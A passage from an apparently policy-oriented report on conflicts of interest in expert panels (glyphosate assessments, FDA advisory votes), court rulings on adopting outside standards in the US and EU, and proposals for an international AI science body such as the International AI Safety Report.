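| Conclusion | "Probably carcinogenic to humans" | Unlikely to pose a cancer risk through the diet |
| Alleged conflict | An adviser went on to work for lawyers suing Monsanto | The chair and co-chair held posts in a research group that Monsanto had funded |

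The pair comes close to a natural experiment on the effect of ties, but the panels differed in three respects at once.

#### Hazard or risk

IARC assesses hazard, meaning whether something can cause harm at all, while JMPR assesses risk at realistic doses. The toxicologist David Eastmond, quoted in EcoWatch's *UN Says Glyphosate ‘Unlikely’ to Cause Cancer*, illustrates the difference with sharks in an aquarium, which are a hazard but pose little risk to visitors. According to WHO's *Food safety*, the two processes are complementary, and JMPR planned its session because of IARC's findings on the pesticides glyphosate, diazinon and malathion.

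That explanation accounts for much of the disagreement between these two panels. JMPR could not rule out that glyphosate causes cancer in mice at very high doses, which is compatible with a hazard finding. It also judged diazinon and malathion unlikely to cause cancer through the diet, though IARC had called both probable carcinogens. A tie to Monsanto would not obviously explain the diazinon and malathion results.

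The European Chemicals Agency assesses hazard, as IARC does, yet in 2022 it found that glyphosate did not warrant a cancer classification, so the difference between hazard and risk does not explain why other regulators disagreed with IARC. Henderson reports in *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data* that the agency stood by its decision after reviewing a newer study that reported cancers at low doses. A workshop described in *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent* concluded that the European and American regulators disagreed with IARC mainly over how to interpret the animal studies.

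A 1983 experiment shows how agencies could reach different conclusions about glyphosate from the same data. Researchers fed male mice either no glyphosate or one of three doses. In order of increasing dose, kidney tumours appeared in 1 of 49, 0 of 49, 1 of 50 and 3 of 50 animals. A trend test, which asks whether tumours increase with dose across all the groups, gives a probability of 0.034 that chance alone would produce a pattern this strong, below the usual cut-off of 0.05. Comparing only the top dose with the untreated mice gives about 0.32, well above the cut-off. IARC counted the trend as evidence. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and EFSA, the EU's food safety authority, gave the lack of significant differences between pairs of groups as one reason to discount such trends, although the EPA's own guidelines accept a significant result on either test as sufficient.

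The workshop report correctly argues that requiring a significant result on both tests makes regulators more likely to miss a real effect. But accepting a significant result on either test makes false alarms more likely. A pathologist may examine twenty kinds of tumour in one study, and chance alone would produce about one "significant" trend at a cut-off of 0.05.

The one tumour among the untreated mice was missing from the original count. A pathologist hired by Monsanto reported it after re-examining the slides, and later reviewers counted it too. The pathologist may well have been right, but counting the tumour makes the trend look weaker, so the company had a reason to pay for another look at that group.

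#### Published or company studies

IARC uses only publicly available evidence so that others can check its reasoning. Regulators, like JMPR, also use manufacturers' own studies. The two sets of evidence differ on whether glyphosate damages genes. *Novel strategies and new tools to curtail the health effects of pesticides* reports that US and EU regulators relied mostly on industry tests, about 1 per cent of which were positive. Charles Benbrook, an agricultural economist who has testified for people suing Monsanto, counted 83 positive results among the 118 published tests in IARC's tables, or 70 per cent.

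A gap that large doesn't show that companies falsified anything, though it looks suspicious. The industry studies mostly followed standard protocols and tested glyphosate itself. Many academic studies tested commercial mixtures, which contain other chemicals, or used less standard methods and species. Journals also prefer positive results, so the share of positive results among published studies is probably too high.

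Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues (2017), seven scientists from EFSA and Germany's risk assessment institute, gave the regulators' side in *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity*. They wrote that different data could partly explain why the regulators and IARC disagreed, but that the two also used different methods to weigh the evidence. Critics found the European process hard to check. *The need for independent research on the health effects of glyphosate-based herbicides* says that the review groups included scientists who did not disclose their names or financial interests.

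IARC's rule also has a drawback. In 2015 IARC left out glyphosate data from a large American study of farm workers because the researchers had not yet published them. The results, published in 2018, covered about 54,000 people licensed to apply pesticides and showed no overall link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, the cancer that most concerned IARC. The chair of IARC's glyphosate group was one of the study's scientists and already knew of the data in 2015.

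#### The members' ties

Alan Boobis, who chaired the JMPR session, was also vice-president of the European branch of the International Life Sciences Institute, a research organisation with industry funding. His co-chair, Angelo Moretto, sat on the board of a related institute. The *Guardian* reported in May 2016 that the organisation had received $500,000 from Monsanto and $528,500 from a pesticide trade body in 2012. Boobis replied that his posts were unpaid and that he held them as a public-sector scientist.

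Defenders of glyphosate point to Christopher Portier, an American statistician who advised IARC's group as an "invited specialist", a role with no vote. Within weeks of IARC's announcement, he agreed to work for law firms preparing cancer claims against Monsanto, and by 2017 he had earned about $160,000 from this. Portier said the work had not influenced his views. A policy like the IPCC's, which applies only to current interests, would not have covered this work. He later reanalysed the rodent studies in *A comprehensive analysis of the animal carcinogenicity data for glyphosate* and disagreed with the regulators' reading of them.

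The two panels considered different questions and evidence, which is enough to explain why they disagreed. Ties may still have affected how members weighed borderline results like the mouse tumours, but comparing two panels can't show whether they did.

#### The dispute up to late 2026

In December 2025 a toxicology journal retracted an influential review from 2000 that had found glyphosate safe. Emails released in court eight years earlier had indicated that Monsanto employees wrote much of it without being named as authors. By June 2026 a publisher was investigating two more glyphosate papers, whose authors denied any ghostwriting (Retraction Watch, *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims*, 2026). The toxicologists Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues argue in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*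 that the first retraction should be reversed. The EPA has said that its new assessment will not rely on the retracted review (The New Lede, *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study*, 2025). The affair weakens the case for simply preferring published studies, because a company can influence those too.

The EPA's judgement now has more legal weight. On 25 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled 7 to 2 that federal pesticide law bars state lawsuits over the lack of a cancer warning on Roundup's label (CBS News, *Supreme Court sides with Monsanto in case over cancer risks*). In September the EPA agreed to work with the US health department on glyphosate research but kept sole authority over the decision. It expects to finish its updated risk assessment in early 2027 (Neeley 2026, *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study*).

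Draft papers from government scientists followed in November. One reviewed human studies and found a "positive association" between glyphosate products and blood cancers such as non-Hodgkin lymphoma, according to Gillam's *New Research Bolsters Evidence That Glyphosate Herbicide Can Cause Cancer* (2026). The epidemiologist Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz, writing as Health Nerd (2026), replied in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer* that the drafts contained no new data and gave little support for a link. The health department had requested the review, and its secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has campaigned against glyphosate for years and once worked on a lawsuit against Monsanto. Rules that cover only company money would miss pressure of this kind. On 5 December, PBS News' *Does this weed killer cause cancer?* (2026) still described researchers as divided.

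### What larger samples show

Medicine offers better statistics because companies sponsor thousands of trials and drug regulators record how their advisers vote.

The main study of sponsorship is a Cochrane review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017). It combined 75 papers that compared drug or device studies by who paid for them. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to have a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

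The sponsored studies scored no worse on the usual quality checks, and somewhat better on blinding (hiding who received the real treatment), so sloppy methods probably don't explain the gap. A company can pick a weak rival drug for comparison, choose a convenient measure of success or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. It may also be good at choosing which products to test, so part of the gap would not be bias.

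A panel mostly reads other people's studies, so evidence on reviewers is more relevant. Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 review articles on whether passive smoking harms health. They found that 94 per cent of reviews by authors with tobacco-industry affiliations concluded that it does not, compared with 13 per cent of other reviews. The gap is probably narrower in most other fields, because tobacco companies were deliberately campaigning to create doubt.

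Lurie and colleagues (2006) studied 221 meetings of the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on medicines, held between 2001 and 2004. At least one voting participant disclosed a conflict at 73 per cent of the meetings, but only about 1 per cent of participants stepped aside. Some kinds of conflict were weakly associated with votes for the medicine under review. Removing everyone with a conflict would have made the votes less favourable at most meetings, but would not have reversed the majority at any.

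Excluding advisers with industry ties would have reversed two FDA panel votes in February 2005 on painkillers that raised the risk of heart attacks. The 32 advisers voted 17 to 13 to keep Bextra on sale and 17 to 15 to let Vioxx return. The *New York Times* reported that ten of them had recent ties to the manufacturers and had voted 9 to 1 in favor of each drug. Without those ten, the panel would have voted 12 to 8 against Bextra and 14 to 8 against Vioxx. Two months later the FDA asked Pfizer to withdraw Bextra despite the panel's vote, and Vioxx never returned to the market.

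Pham-Kanter (2014) used a much larger sample of about 1,400 FDA advisers and nearly 16,000 votes from 1997 to 2011. Advisers whose only ties were to the company seeking approval had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, compared with advisers who had no ties. Advisers who sat on that company's advisory board had 4.97 times the odds. If an adviser without ties had a 50 per cent chance of voting in the company's favour, these odds ratios would correspond to chances of about 60 and 83 per cent. Advisers with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no such tendency.

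Nejstgaard and colleagues (2020) pooled studies of conflicts of interest in medical advice. Committee reports were 1.20 times as likely to favour a product when members had financial conflicts, though the confidence interval (0.99 to 1.45) just includes no effect. For committee reports, clinical guidelines, opinion pieces and narrative reviews combined, the ratio was 1.26 (1.09 to 1.44).

None of these studies assigned ties at random, so they can't prove that money changed anyone's mind. A company will hire a specialist who already thinks well of its drug, and that specialist would have voted for it without a fee. A favourable vote may also be correct. Pham-Kanter's result for advisers with several ties makes it less likely that general enthusiasm for new drugs explains the votes, since that enthusiasm should appear in this group too. Vote counts may also understate the effect of ties, because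 a respected member can persuade colleagues who have none.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What the panel does | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidential disclosure | Collects a list of interests and judges it privately | Outsiders can't check the list or the judgement |
| Public disclosure | Publishes the list | Readers may not know how much to discount the advice |
| Recusal | Keeps a member out of particular decisions | The member can still influence colleagues on related ones |
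| Exclusion | Refuses people with certain ties | The panel may lose expertise, and ties can begin later |
| Pooled funding | Takes money from several sources through a neutral body | The funders can all cut their contributions |

Panel members may answer more frankly on confidential forms, but disclosure is also meant to reassure outsiders, and confidential forms do little to achieve that. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* warns that allegations of conflict can undermine a report even when the panel is fully competent.

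Public disclosure lets journalists and rivals check the list, but it can also make advice more biased. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked volunteers to guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers whose pay depended on accuracy suggested $16.48 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guess was too high suggested $20.16, and when they also had to disclose this incentive they suggested $24.16. Perhaps they felt that the warning entitled them to exaggerate. The guessers discounted the advice too little and earned less than those whose advisers disclosed nothing. The effect is probably smaller among scientists on a panel, who have reputations to protect and colleagues who can contradict them.

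Exclusion is the strictest remedy for a conflict of interest. The Scientists' Coalition, a group of researchers that advises negotiators on a plastics treaty, restricts anyone who is employed or funded by a plastics business. For other interests, its steering committee can choose measures ranging from a declaration at meetings to expulsion (Scientists’ Coalition's *Scientists Coalition Transparency Policy* (2023)).

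The usual objection to excluding experts with conflicts of interest is that it removes the people who know most, and some evidence supports this. Consultants for the FDA compared the qualifications of its advisers in 2007 and found that those who had needed a waiver for a conflict tended to have more expertise. They could not establish whether equally qualified people without conflicts were available. That same year, Congress told the FDA to reduce its use of waivers. The agency then had trouble filling seats, and Congress dropped the target in 2012. Neither the difference in expertise nor the vacancies show that panels with fewer conflicts gave worse advice.

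A panel can also draw on conflicted experts' knowledge without giving them a vote. IARC's invited specialists can answer questions but don't draft the conclusions or vote on them, although critics may disregard this distinction, as the row over Portier shows. Pham-Kanter's findings suggest another compromise of barring people who sit on the affected company's advisory board or depend on that company alone, and being more lenient with those who work for several rivals. This would matter a good deal for frontier AI, where a blanket ban would exclude much of the field.

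Pooled funding addresses conflicts of interest that arise from who pays for research. The Health Effects Institute in Boston, which studies air pollution, gets about half its core budget from the EPA and half from vehicle makers, and neither chooses which results it publishes. In the 1990s industry groups disputed a Harvard study that linked fine particles to early deaths. The institute had a separate team reanalyse the original data, and in 2000 that team confirmed the main finding, although it was unwelcome to the vehicle makers. ICRP also takes money from governments and industry, but its contributions are voluntary. Companies would find it harder to withhold a compulsory levy like Italy's, which has charged drug companies 5 per cent of their spending on promotion to fund independent trials.

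The rules for panel members would not correct a biased set of studies, and the Cochrane figures suggest that much of the bias comes from the studies. After the glyphosate dispute, the European Parliament called for pesticide approvals to be based on published studies by independent scientists. The EU kept company studies but made them more open. Since March 2021, EFSA has published the studies companies submit, and companies have had to notify EFSA when they commission a study to support an application, before they know the result. If a notified study is missing from the application, the company has to explain why.

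## Court rulings on adopting outside standards, 2006 to 2025

A government that trusts an expert body might want each revision of that body's limits to become law without another vote. Constitutional law restricts this in both the United States and the European Union. American courts have mostly asked whether a public authority still makes the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice has accepted standards written by private organisations, but it treats them as part of EU law, so judges can interpret them and the public has a right to read them.

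### Methyl bromide and the limits of a treaty decision

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten its limits through adjustments and make less formal "decisions" about how to apply it. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled on whether such decisions are enforceable American law.

Congress had written the treaty into the Clean Air Act in two ways. The Act's definition of the Protocol is a dynamic reference, because it includes adjustments that the parties adopt, with no cut-off date. Congress later added a static reference for methyl bromide, a soil fumigant, by telling the EPA to follow the treaty's phase-out schedule "as in effect on October 21, 1998".

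The treaty ended production in developed countries from 2005, except for uses that the parties agreed were critical. For 2005 they allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes, of which 7,659 could be newly produced and the rest had to come from existing stocks. Their decisions also called on each country to take account of its stocks and minimise its use as far as feasible. The EPA permitted all 7,659 tonnes of new production, although the evidence suggested that American stocks were at least as large as the full allowance. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued. Its expert estimated that the new production would cause more than 10 deaths and more than 2,000 non-fatal skin cancers.

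The court ruled against NRDC, holding that the parties' decisions were not "law" under the Clean Air Act, so it did not matter whether the EPA had followed them. If they were law, the judges reasoned, Congress would have either given an international body the power to make law or allowed a treaty to be changed without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. The judges avoided that constitutional problem by reading the treaty as a continuing political commitment, which other countries could enforce through negotiation. They gave the example of a fuel-saving treaty with Germany and France, and said that if the countries' representatives later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, nobody would think the agreement had changed American traffic law.

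This ruling is narrow because the court interpreted one statute and one treaty, and did not hold that Congress could never make such decisions binding. Judge Harry Edwards wrote separately to stress that the holding was "precise and limited". The treaty gave no conditions for the exemption, so the decisions filled a gap instead of explaining an unclear term. Both sides agreed that the decisions were not adjustments, so the court did not rule on the Act's dynamic reference to adjustments. But Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), published a week after the ruling, noted that most commentators were taken with the constitutional passage. Anyone challenging an AI law tied to an international panel would probably start with that passage too.

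### Private bodies and the agency's final say

Delegating stand-setting to a UN panel would raise the problem in the methyl bromide case, but delegating it to a private charity like ICRP would raise a different one, which American courts call private nondelegation. The main precedents come from the coal industry. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest. It called this delegation "in its most obnoxious form", because the producers' interests often conflicted with those of the firms they governed. Congress then let boards of coal companies propose minimum prices that a government agency could approve, reject or change, and the Court upheld this in 1940.

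The Supreme Court returned to the question in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telecommunications companies have to pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet services for poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) relies on a private non-profit company to run the fund. Each quarter that company estimates the fund's costs and adds up the revenue that the carriers expect, and the FCC uses these figures to set a rate:

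contribution rate = projected costs of the fund ÷ projected revenue of all carriers

For the first quarter of 2022, carriers owed 25.2 per cent of their expected revenue. Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued that Congress had given the FCC too much power and that the FCC had given the company too much. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the two delegations together were unconstitutional. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling in June 2025 by 6 votes to 3.

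On the first argument, Congress only has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Court found one in the Act's requirement that contributions be "sufficient" for the fund's purposes and its limits on which services the FCC could subsidise. The *Harvard Law Review*'s commentary on the case, also titled *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, counts only two statutes that the Court has struck down for delegating too much, both in 1935. The Court has accepted an instruction to set air-quality limits "requisite to protect the public health", so an AI statute that named the harms to prevent would probably meet this test too.

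The Court's answer to the second argument is more useful for an expert body. The Court held that the company only advised, because its projections could not take effect "without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given". Consumers' Research had complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the figures. The Court replied that the number of rejections was not the legal test and could mislead, since the company and the FCC might settle their differences informally beforehand. On that reasoning, a regulator could accept every recommendation from an AI panel for ten years without breaking the rule, provided it had the power to refuse and formally approved each one.

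The decision leaves several questions open:

- **Approval by silence.** The FCC's rules treat the rate as approved if the agency makes no change within 14 days of publishing it. The Court accepted this because the FCC had already reviewed the figures. A law under which a panel's limits took effect unless a regulator objected might not get the same treatment.
- **Policy choices.** The company's job was mostly accounting, and FCC rules barred it from making policy. A limit on how much danger to allow is a policy choice. The coal boards' price proposals were hardly neutral arithmetic either, though, so a body can probably recommend policy if an agency decides.
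- **Independent regulators.** Justice Kavanaugh joined the majority but wrote that delegation to an agency whose heads the president can't freely dismiss raises serious constitutional problems. An AI regulator with that protection could face a challenge even if its relationship with the panel were lawful. Majone's argument for delegation, by contrast, depends on shielding the regulator from elections.
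- **The doctrine itself.** Justice Jackson doubted that the Constitution contains a separate rule against private delegation, while the three dissenters wanted stricter limits on what Congress can hand over.
- **International bodies.** The case did not involve one. Kavanaugh wrote that the limits on delegation are weaker in foreign affairs and national security, but he meant delegation to the president, so it is unclear whether that would help a treaty body.

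Lower courts still disagree about how much public control over private regulators is enough. In 2020 Congress let a private corporation write and enforce national rules for thoroughbred racing. The Fifth Circuit held this unconstitutional in 2022 because the corporation's rule-making was not subordinate to the Federal Trade Commission. Congress responded by letting the commission change the corporation's rules. In 2024 the court accepted that this had fixed the problem with rule-making, as 600 Camp's *Off to the Races* (2024) reports, but it rejected enforcement by the corporation.

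The Supreme Court then told the appeals courts to reconsider the racing cases in light of *Consumers' Research*. The Sixth Circuit upheld the law again in December 2025, according to TDN's *Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals Reverses District Court Decision on HISA*. The Fifth Circuit (2026) stood by its earlier ruling. The law firm FBT Gibbons expected the dispute to return to the Supreme Court (*Off to the Races*, 2026). Until the Court settles it, a private AI body would be safer recommending limits and leaving inspections and fines to a regulator.

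### European standards that become law

The EU's Meroni doctrine, named after a 1958 judgment, lets an EU institution delegate clearly defined executive powers to an outside body if the institution can supervise their use. It may not delegate wide discretion to make policy.

Private organisations nevertheless write many of the EU's product standards. Since 1985 the EU has often put only the essential requirements into law and left the technical detail to European standards organisations, as *The harmonized standards before the ECJ* explains. The European Commission, the EU's executive, requests a standard, checks the draft and publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*. Regulators presume that a product meeting this "harmonised standard" meets the law. Manufacturers may prove compliance in other ways, but most find it easier to follow the standard. The WTO's presumption in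 favour of Codex standards works similarly but protects governments instead of manufacturers.

In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the Court of Justice held that it could interpret a European standard written by a private organisation, because the standard "forms part of EU law". The builder of a youth centre in Dublin had used crushed stone containing pyrite, spent €1.5 million repairing the cracked building and sued the supplier. An Irish court found that the stone failed the Irish version of the standard, particularly on sulphur. The Court of Justice reasoned that the standard's text determines whether a product gets the presumption. It also noted that the Commission had initiated, managed and monitored the work on the standard, which had no legal effect until the Commission published a reference to it.

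For AI, this would mean judges might have to decide what a technical test requires, such as whether a partial break-in counts in the invented water-plant test. The judgment also confirmed that EU countries can't demand more of a product that meets the standard before letting it on the market. A weak AI threshold with the same legal effect would therefore prevent countries from setting stricter ones. However, the Irish court was not bound by the standard when judging a breach of contract, so a developer could presumably pass the official test and still lose a lawsuit brought by a customer.

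Lawyers disagree about whether the court can also strike down a harmonised standard. *The EP's 'European Standards' Resolution in the wake of James Elliott Construction* (Van Cleynenbreugel and Demoulin, 2017) took the judgment as a sign that the court would review the legality of standards more actively, and noted that the European Parliament had also called for more control over them. The *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* argued instead that the phrase "part of EU law" concerned only the court's power to answer questions from national judges.

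A later case about public access made that narrow reading harder to defend. In 2018 two campaign groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four standards connected with toy safety and chemicals. The Commission refused because the standards organisation held the copyright and sold copies. The EU's lower court upheld the refusal, but the Court of Justice overturned that ruling in March 2024. It held that an overriding public interest required disclosure, because the standards were part of EU law and people need to be able to read the law.

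Kanevskaia (2024), in *Is it really all about the money?*, notes that the court did not abolish the copyright or specify who should publish the texts. The standards organisations warned that free access would damage their finances, but she cites research finding that the organisation in this case earned only about 4.6 per cent of its funding from selling harmonised standards. An AI body whose limits had similar legal force could not count on charging people to read them. It might also find it hard to keep a test secret, a problem the court did not have to consider, and some AI tests work only if developers haven't seen the questions.

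### One statute drafted four ways

Suppose a law reads "developers shall meet the thresholds published by the expert body". In the water-plant example, the threshold is 5 successful break-ins per 100 volunteers, and the body cuts it to 2 a year after the law passes. The law's wording doesn't make clear which number then applies. The drafters could settle this in four ways.

| Drafting option | Wording | Effect of the cut from 5 to 2 |
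| --- | --- | --- |
| Static reference | Developers shall meet the thresholds as published on the day this law passes. | None until lawmakers act |
| Dynamic reference | Developers shall meet the thresholds as revised from time to time. | 2 becomes the legal limit at once |
| Presumption of compliance | Developers shall keep risks acceptably low. Meeting the current thresholds is presumed to be enough. | A developer needs 2 for the presumption, but may prove safety in another way |
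| Duty to adopt or explain | Within 90 days, the regulator shall adopt each new threshold or publish its reasons for refusing. | 2 becomes the limit only if the regulator agrees |

No court has ruled on an AI law of this kind. How courts treat static references is close to settled, but the rest is inference from cases about other subjects.

A static reference is legally safe in both systems because the legislature has chosen the limit itself. The EU would still have to publish the text, since a 2022 judgment described by Kanevskaia held that international standards cited in EU law bind the general public only if the EU has published them in the *Official Journal*. The drawback is that a limit for frontier AI could be out of date within months.

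A dynamic reference carries the most legal risk. If the expert body were private, no American agency would have approved the cut to 2. Defenders of the law could distinguish *Carter Coal*, because independent scientists are not setting rules for their own competitors. But the Supreme Court in *Consumers' Research* described the forbidden arrangement more broadly, as letting "non-governmental entities" govern. If the body were international, a court might follow the D.C. Circuit and read the law narrowly to avoid the constitutional question. Congress has used dynamic wording before, in the Clean Air Act's reference to future adjustments, but governments adopt those adjustments under a treaty that the Senate approved. In the EU, a free choice between 5 and 2 looks like the wide discretion that *Meroni* forbids. A narrow instruction, such as updating a test to detect the same level of risk,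 would be easier to defend.

The presumption of compliance is close to the system the EU already uses, including for AI. But the Commission would have to approve each revision, because the court in *James Elliott* relied heavily on the Commission's control. None of the American rulings above concerns a presumption. A presumption that developers can do without is probably easier to defend than a mandatory limit, but less so if proving safety another way is impractical. The body could raise the threshold from 5 to 10, which would weaken the public's protection without any official agreeing to it. Requiring the regulator to approve each change would remove most of that risk.

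Among the options that can keep up with new advice, a duty to adopt or explain fits the American rulings best because the regulator makes the final decision. It probably satisfies *Meroni* for the same reason, if the law sets clear limits on what the regulator may adopt. If Congress made a threshold take effect automatically when the regulator missed the 90-day deadline, that would bring back the unsettled question of whether silence can count as approval. The regulator can also publish its reasons and keep refusing the advice, as the NRC has done with ICRP's limit for the lens of the eye.

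## Proposals for an international AI science body, 2023 to 2025

Requiring a regulator to adopt a scientific body's advice or explain why it hasn't is useful only if such a body exists. In early 2023, there was no international one for frontier AI. Most people who proposed one over the next two years modelled it on the IPCC and wanted it to produce assessments. A smaller group wanted it to set standards as well, with trade penalties for states that failed to meet them.

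### The panel that company heads proposed

On 27 October 2023, a few days before the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Suleyman, Cuéllar and five colleagues published *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. They proposed a body that would regularly assess what AI models can do, how fast they are improving and what risks follow. It would draw experts from companies, universities, governments and civil society, and help to produce measurements where none existed. It would have no power to regulate or make policy.

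Two of the seven authors then ran companies that trained frontier models, Mustafa Suleyman at Inflection AI and Dario Amodei at Anthropic. A third author, Eric Schmidt, had run Google from 2001 to 2011.

The plan suited such companies in at least two ways. The panel would have no regulatory power, so it couldn't impose limits on anyone. It would also have to "respect and protect corporate intellectual property", so that developers would feel comfortable sharing detailed information. But a panel that depends on voluntary sharing has a reason not to upset the companies that share. The plan's aims included stable funding and analysis free of commercial bias, yet its published summary contains no rule on who may sit on the panel and leaves the funding for later discussion.

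Authorship alone is weak evidence of capture, though. The IPCC also avoids recommendations, and no company designed it that way. Two Microsoft employees co-wrote one of the toughest proposals of 2023, a scheme of licences and trade bans described below. They may still have had their employer's interests in mind, since a large company may welcome strict rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. For the 2023 panel, the rules on membership and funding would have mattered more than who first suggested it, but the plan left those rules open.

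### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley agreed on a report rather than a panel, and the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page. The second edition came out on 3 February 2026 and was meant to inform discussions at a summit in India shortly afterwards (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026).

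The procedure gives states a voice but no vote:

- The 30 nations invited to Bletchley, the UN, the EU and the OECD, a club of mostly wealthy countries, can each nominate one adviser.
- The advisers comment on the content, and the UK government expects them to promote the findings at home.
- The chair has ultimate responsibility for the report and makes the final decisions.
- The report stays neutral on policy and makes no recommendations.

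More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report states that these experts, led by the chair, had "full discretion" over its content (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

The UK government named the IPCC's practice as an inspiration for the AI report's principles, but the two have nearly opposite editing rules. Any government can delay approval of a line in an IPCC summary, whereas a government that dislikes a line in the AI report can only try to persuade Bengio, so the report depends heavily on his judgement.

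The report's appointments and continuity are less secure. The British government alone commissioned it and chose the chair, and the original rules covered only the two versions of the first report. A later British government could decline to commission another edition without dismissing anyone.

The advisers come from government, academia and industry. Canada nominated its chief science adviser and Brazil a computer science professor. Counter Terror Business' *International AI expert panel unveiled* reported that Japan nominated Hiroaki Kitano, the chief technology officer of Sony. A state can therefore appoint a company executive, but advisers have no power over the text.

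The report's writers can use research that has not been peer reviewed. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher and one of the writers, explains in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) that they judge sources by originality, impact, and openness about methods and limitations. Allowing such research makes sense because findings in this field can be out of date before a journal publishes them. It presumably also lets in companies' accounts of their own models, which outsiders may be unable to replicate.

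The United States declined to back the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, as Bengio confirmed when it came out, while China, the UK and the EU supported it. The report's procedure gives governments little control, but more control would probably not have kept the United States in, because it also left the IPCC, where governments have more.

There is little evidence that any government has used the report to write a rule. The clearest official response is the Australian government's page *International AI safety report 2025* (2025, updated June 2026), which lists the Australian contributors and describes the report as information to support policymaking, but doesn't tie it to any legal requirement. The lack of resulting rules isn't surprising, because the report makes no recommendations and so sets no numerical limits that a ministry could adopt. Officials may still have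 relied on it when deciding which risks to regulate, but such influence rarely leaves a public record.

### How close governments should be

People who wanted something more permanent than the Safety Report disagreed about how much control to give governments. Governments that help write the findings, as they do with the IPCC's summaries, can weaken them but will find it hard to disown them.

#### Two separate tracks

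In August 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024) published a paper from a workshop held the month before. It has many authors, who did not all agree with every point. They praised how much the UK-led report had achieved in a short time and proposed dividing the work between two institutions, which the summary *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* describes. The UN would bring governments together to build consensus on broad policy questions, accepting that this is slow. A separate organisation would assess only the extreme risks of powerful AI, publish more often, rely on academic experts and feed its results into the UN's work.

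Separating the science from policy negotiations would keep diplomatic disputes from delaying the science. The ozone treaty has a similar separation, but it also obliges governments to review their limits using the experts' reports. Without such a duty, governments at the UN could ignore the AI findings.

#### Forty governments with a vote

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, wanted governments inside the process. They wrote in April 2025, while UN members were negotiating a draft resolution. Their plan has three layers:

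1. A council of 40 states, elected by the UN General Assembly, approves the experts and the final annual report.
2. A committee of 15 to 20 experts drafts that report. The UN Secretary-General proposes its members.
3. Four working groups, each with another 15 to 20 experts, study capabilities and risks, effects on society, access to AI, and sustainable development.

The experts' text would be the default. Any council member could add a footnote recording its dissent, but changing the wording would take a two-thirds vote of the council, or 27 states if all 40 voted.

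Suppose the draft contains the 12 in 100 finding from the invented water-plant case. At the IPCC, the state that hosts the model's developer could hold up the sentence by itself. Under this plan, it would need 26 other states' support to remove it. But IPCC authors can refuse a change that contradicts their evidence. Morse and colleagues give their experts no such veto, so 27 states could rewrite the sentence even if every expert objected. Approving the report also takes a two-thirds vote, so 14 states could block the whole report.

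The paper defends the political role by arguing that states will publicise and use a report they have approved. It cites civil aviation and nuclear energy, where councils of about 35 states oversee technical work. It proposes voting instead of consensus mainly for speed, since the panel would report every year.

The working groups would publish their own reports, first as drafts, without the council's approval. This would limit the damage a hostile majority could do, because readers could compare the experts' findings with the version that governments had amended. The IPCC's full reports provide a similar check on its summaries.

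The plan is stricter about companies. The expert committee would exclude anyone who currently works for industry or government, or earns significant consulting fees from either, but former employees could join. Each working group could include up to three people with industry ties, and developers would have a separate advisory council. These rules would keep companies' knowledge available without giving them control of the main report, but they don't address conflicts of interest among experts who hope to work for a developer soon.

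#### A conference without governments

Bommasani proposed that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, take on consensus formation, in which scientists work out what they can agree on. He distinguishes this from synthesis, which collects the evidence. In his view, the Safety Report does synthesis well, but nobody does consensus formation. NeurIPS, which more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, could begin with a standing working group, a dedicated track for papers, and debates with surveys before and after them.

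His case for keeping away from states rests partly on how quickly the politics of the AI summits changed. At Bletchley in 2023, US Vice President Kamala Harris called for addressing the full range of AI risks. In Paris in 2025, her successor, J.D. Vance, said he had come to discuss opportunity, not safety. A scientific process tied to the summits would have had to survive that change.

NeurIPS has a different problem, which Bommasani acknowledges. It depends heavily on the AI industry for money, and the industry is well represented among its leaders and attendees. He thinks the conference can handle this in much the same way as it handles conflicts of interest when reviewing papers. That seems too optimistic, because an organiser can usually find a reviewer with no stake in a particular paper, but the conference's main funders all have a stake in which models the law should cover.

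| Body or plan | Who chooses the leading experts | Who settles the text | What an objecting state can do |
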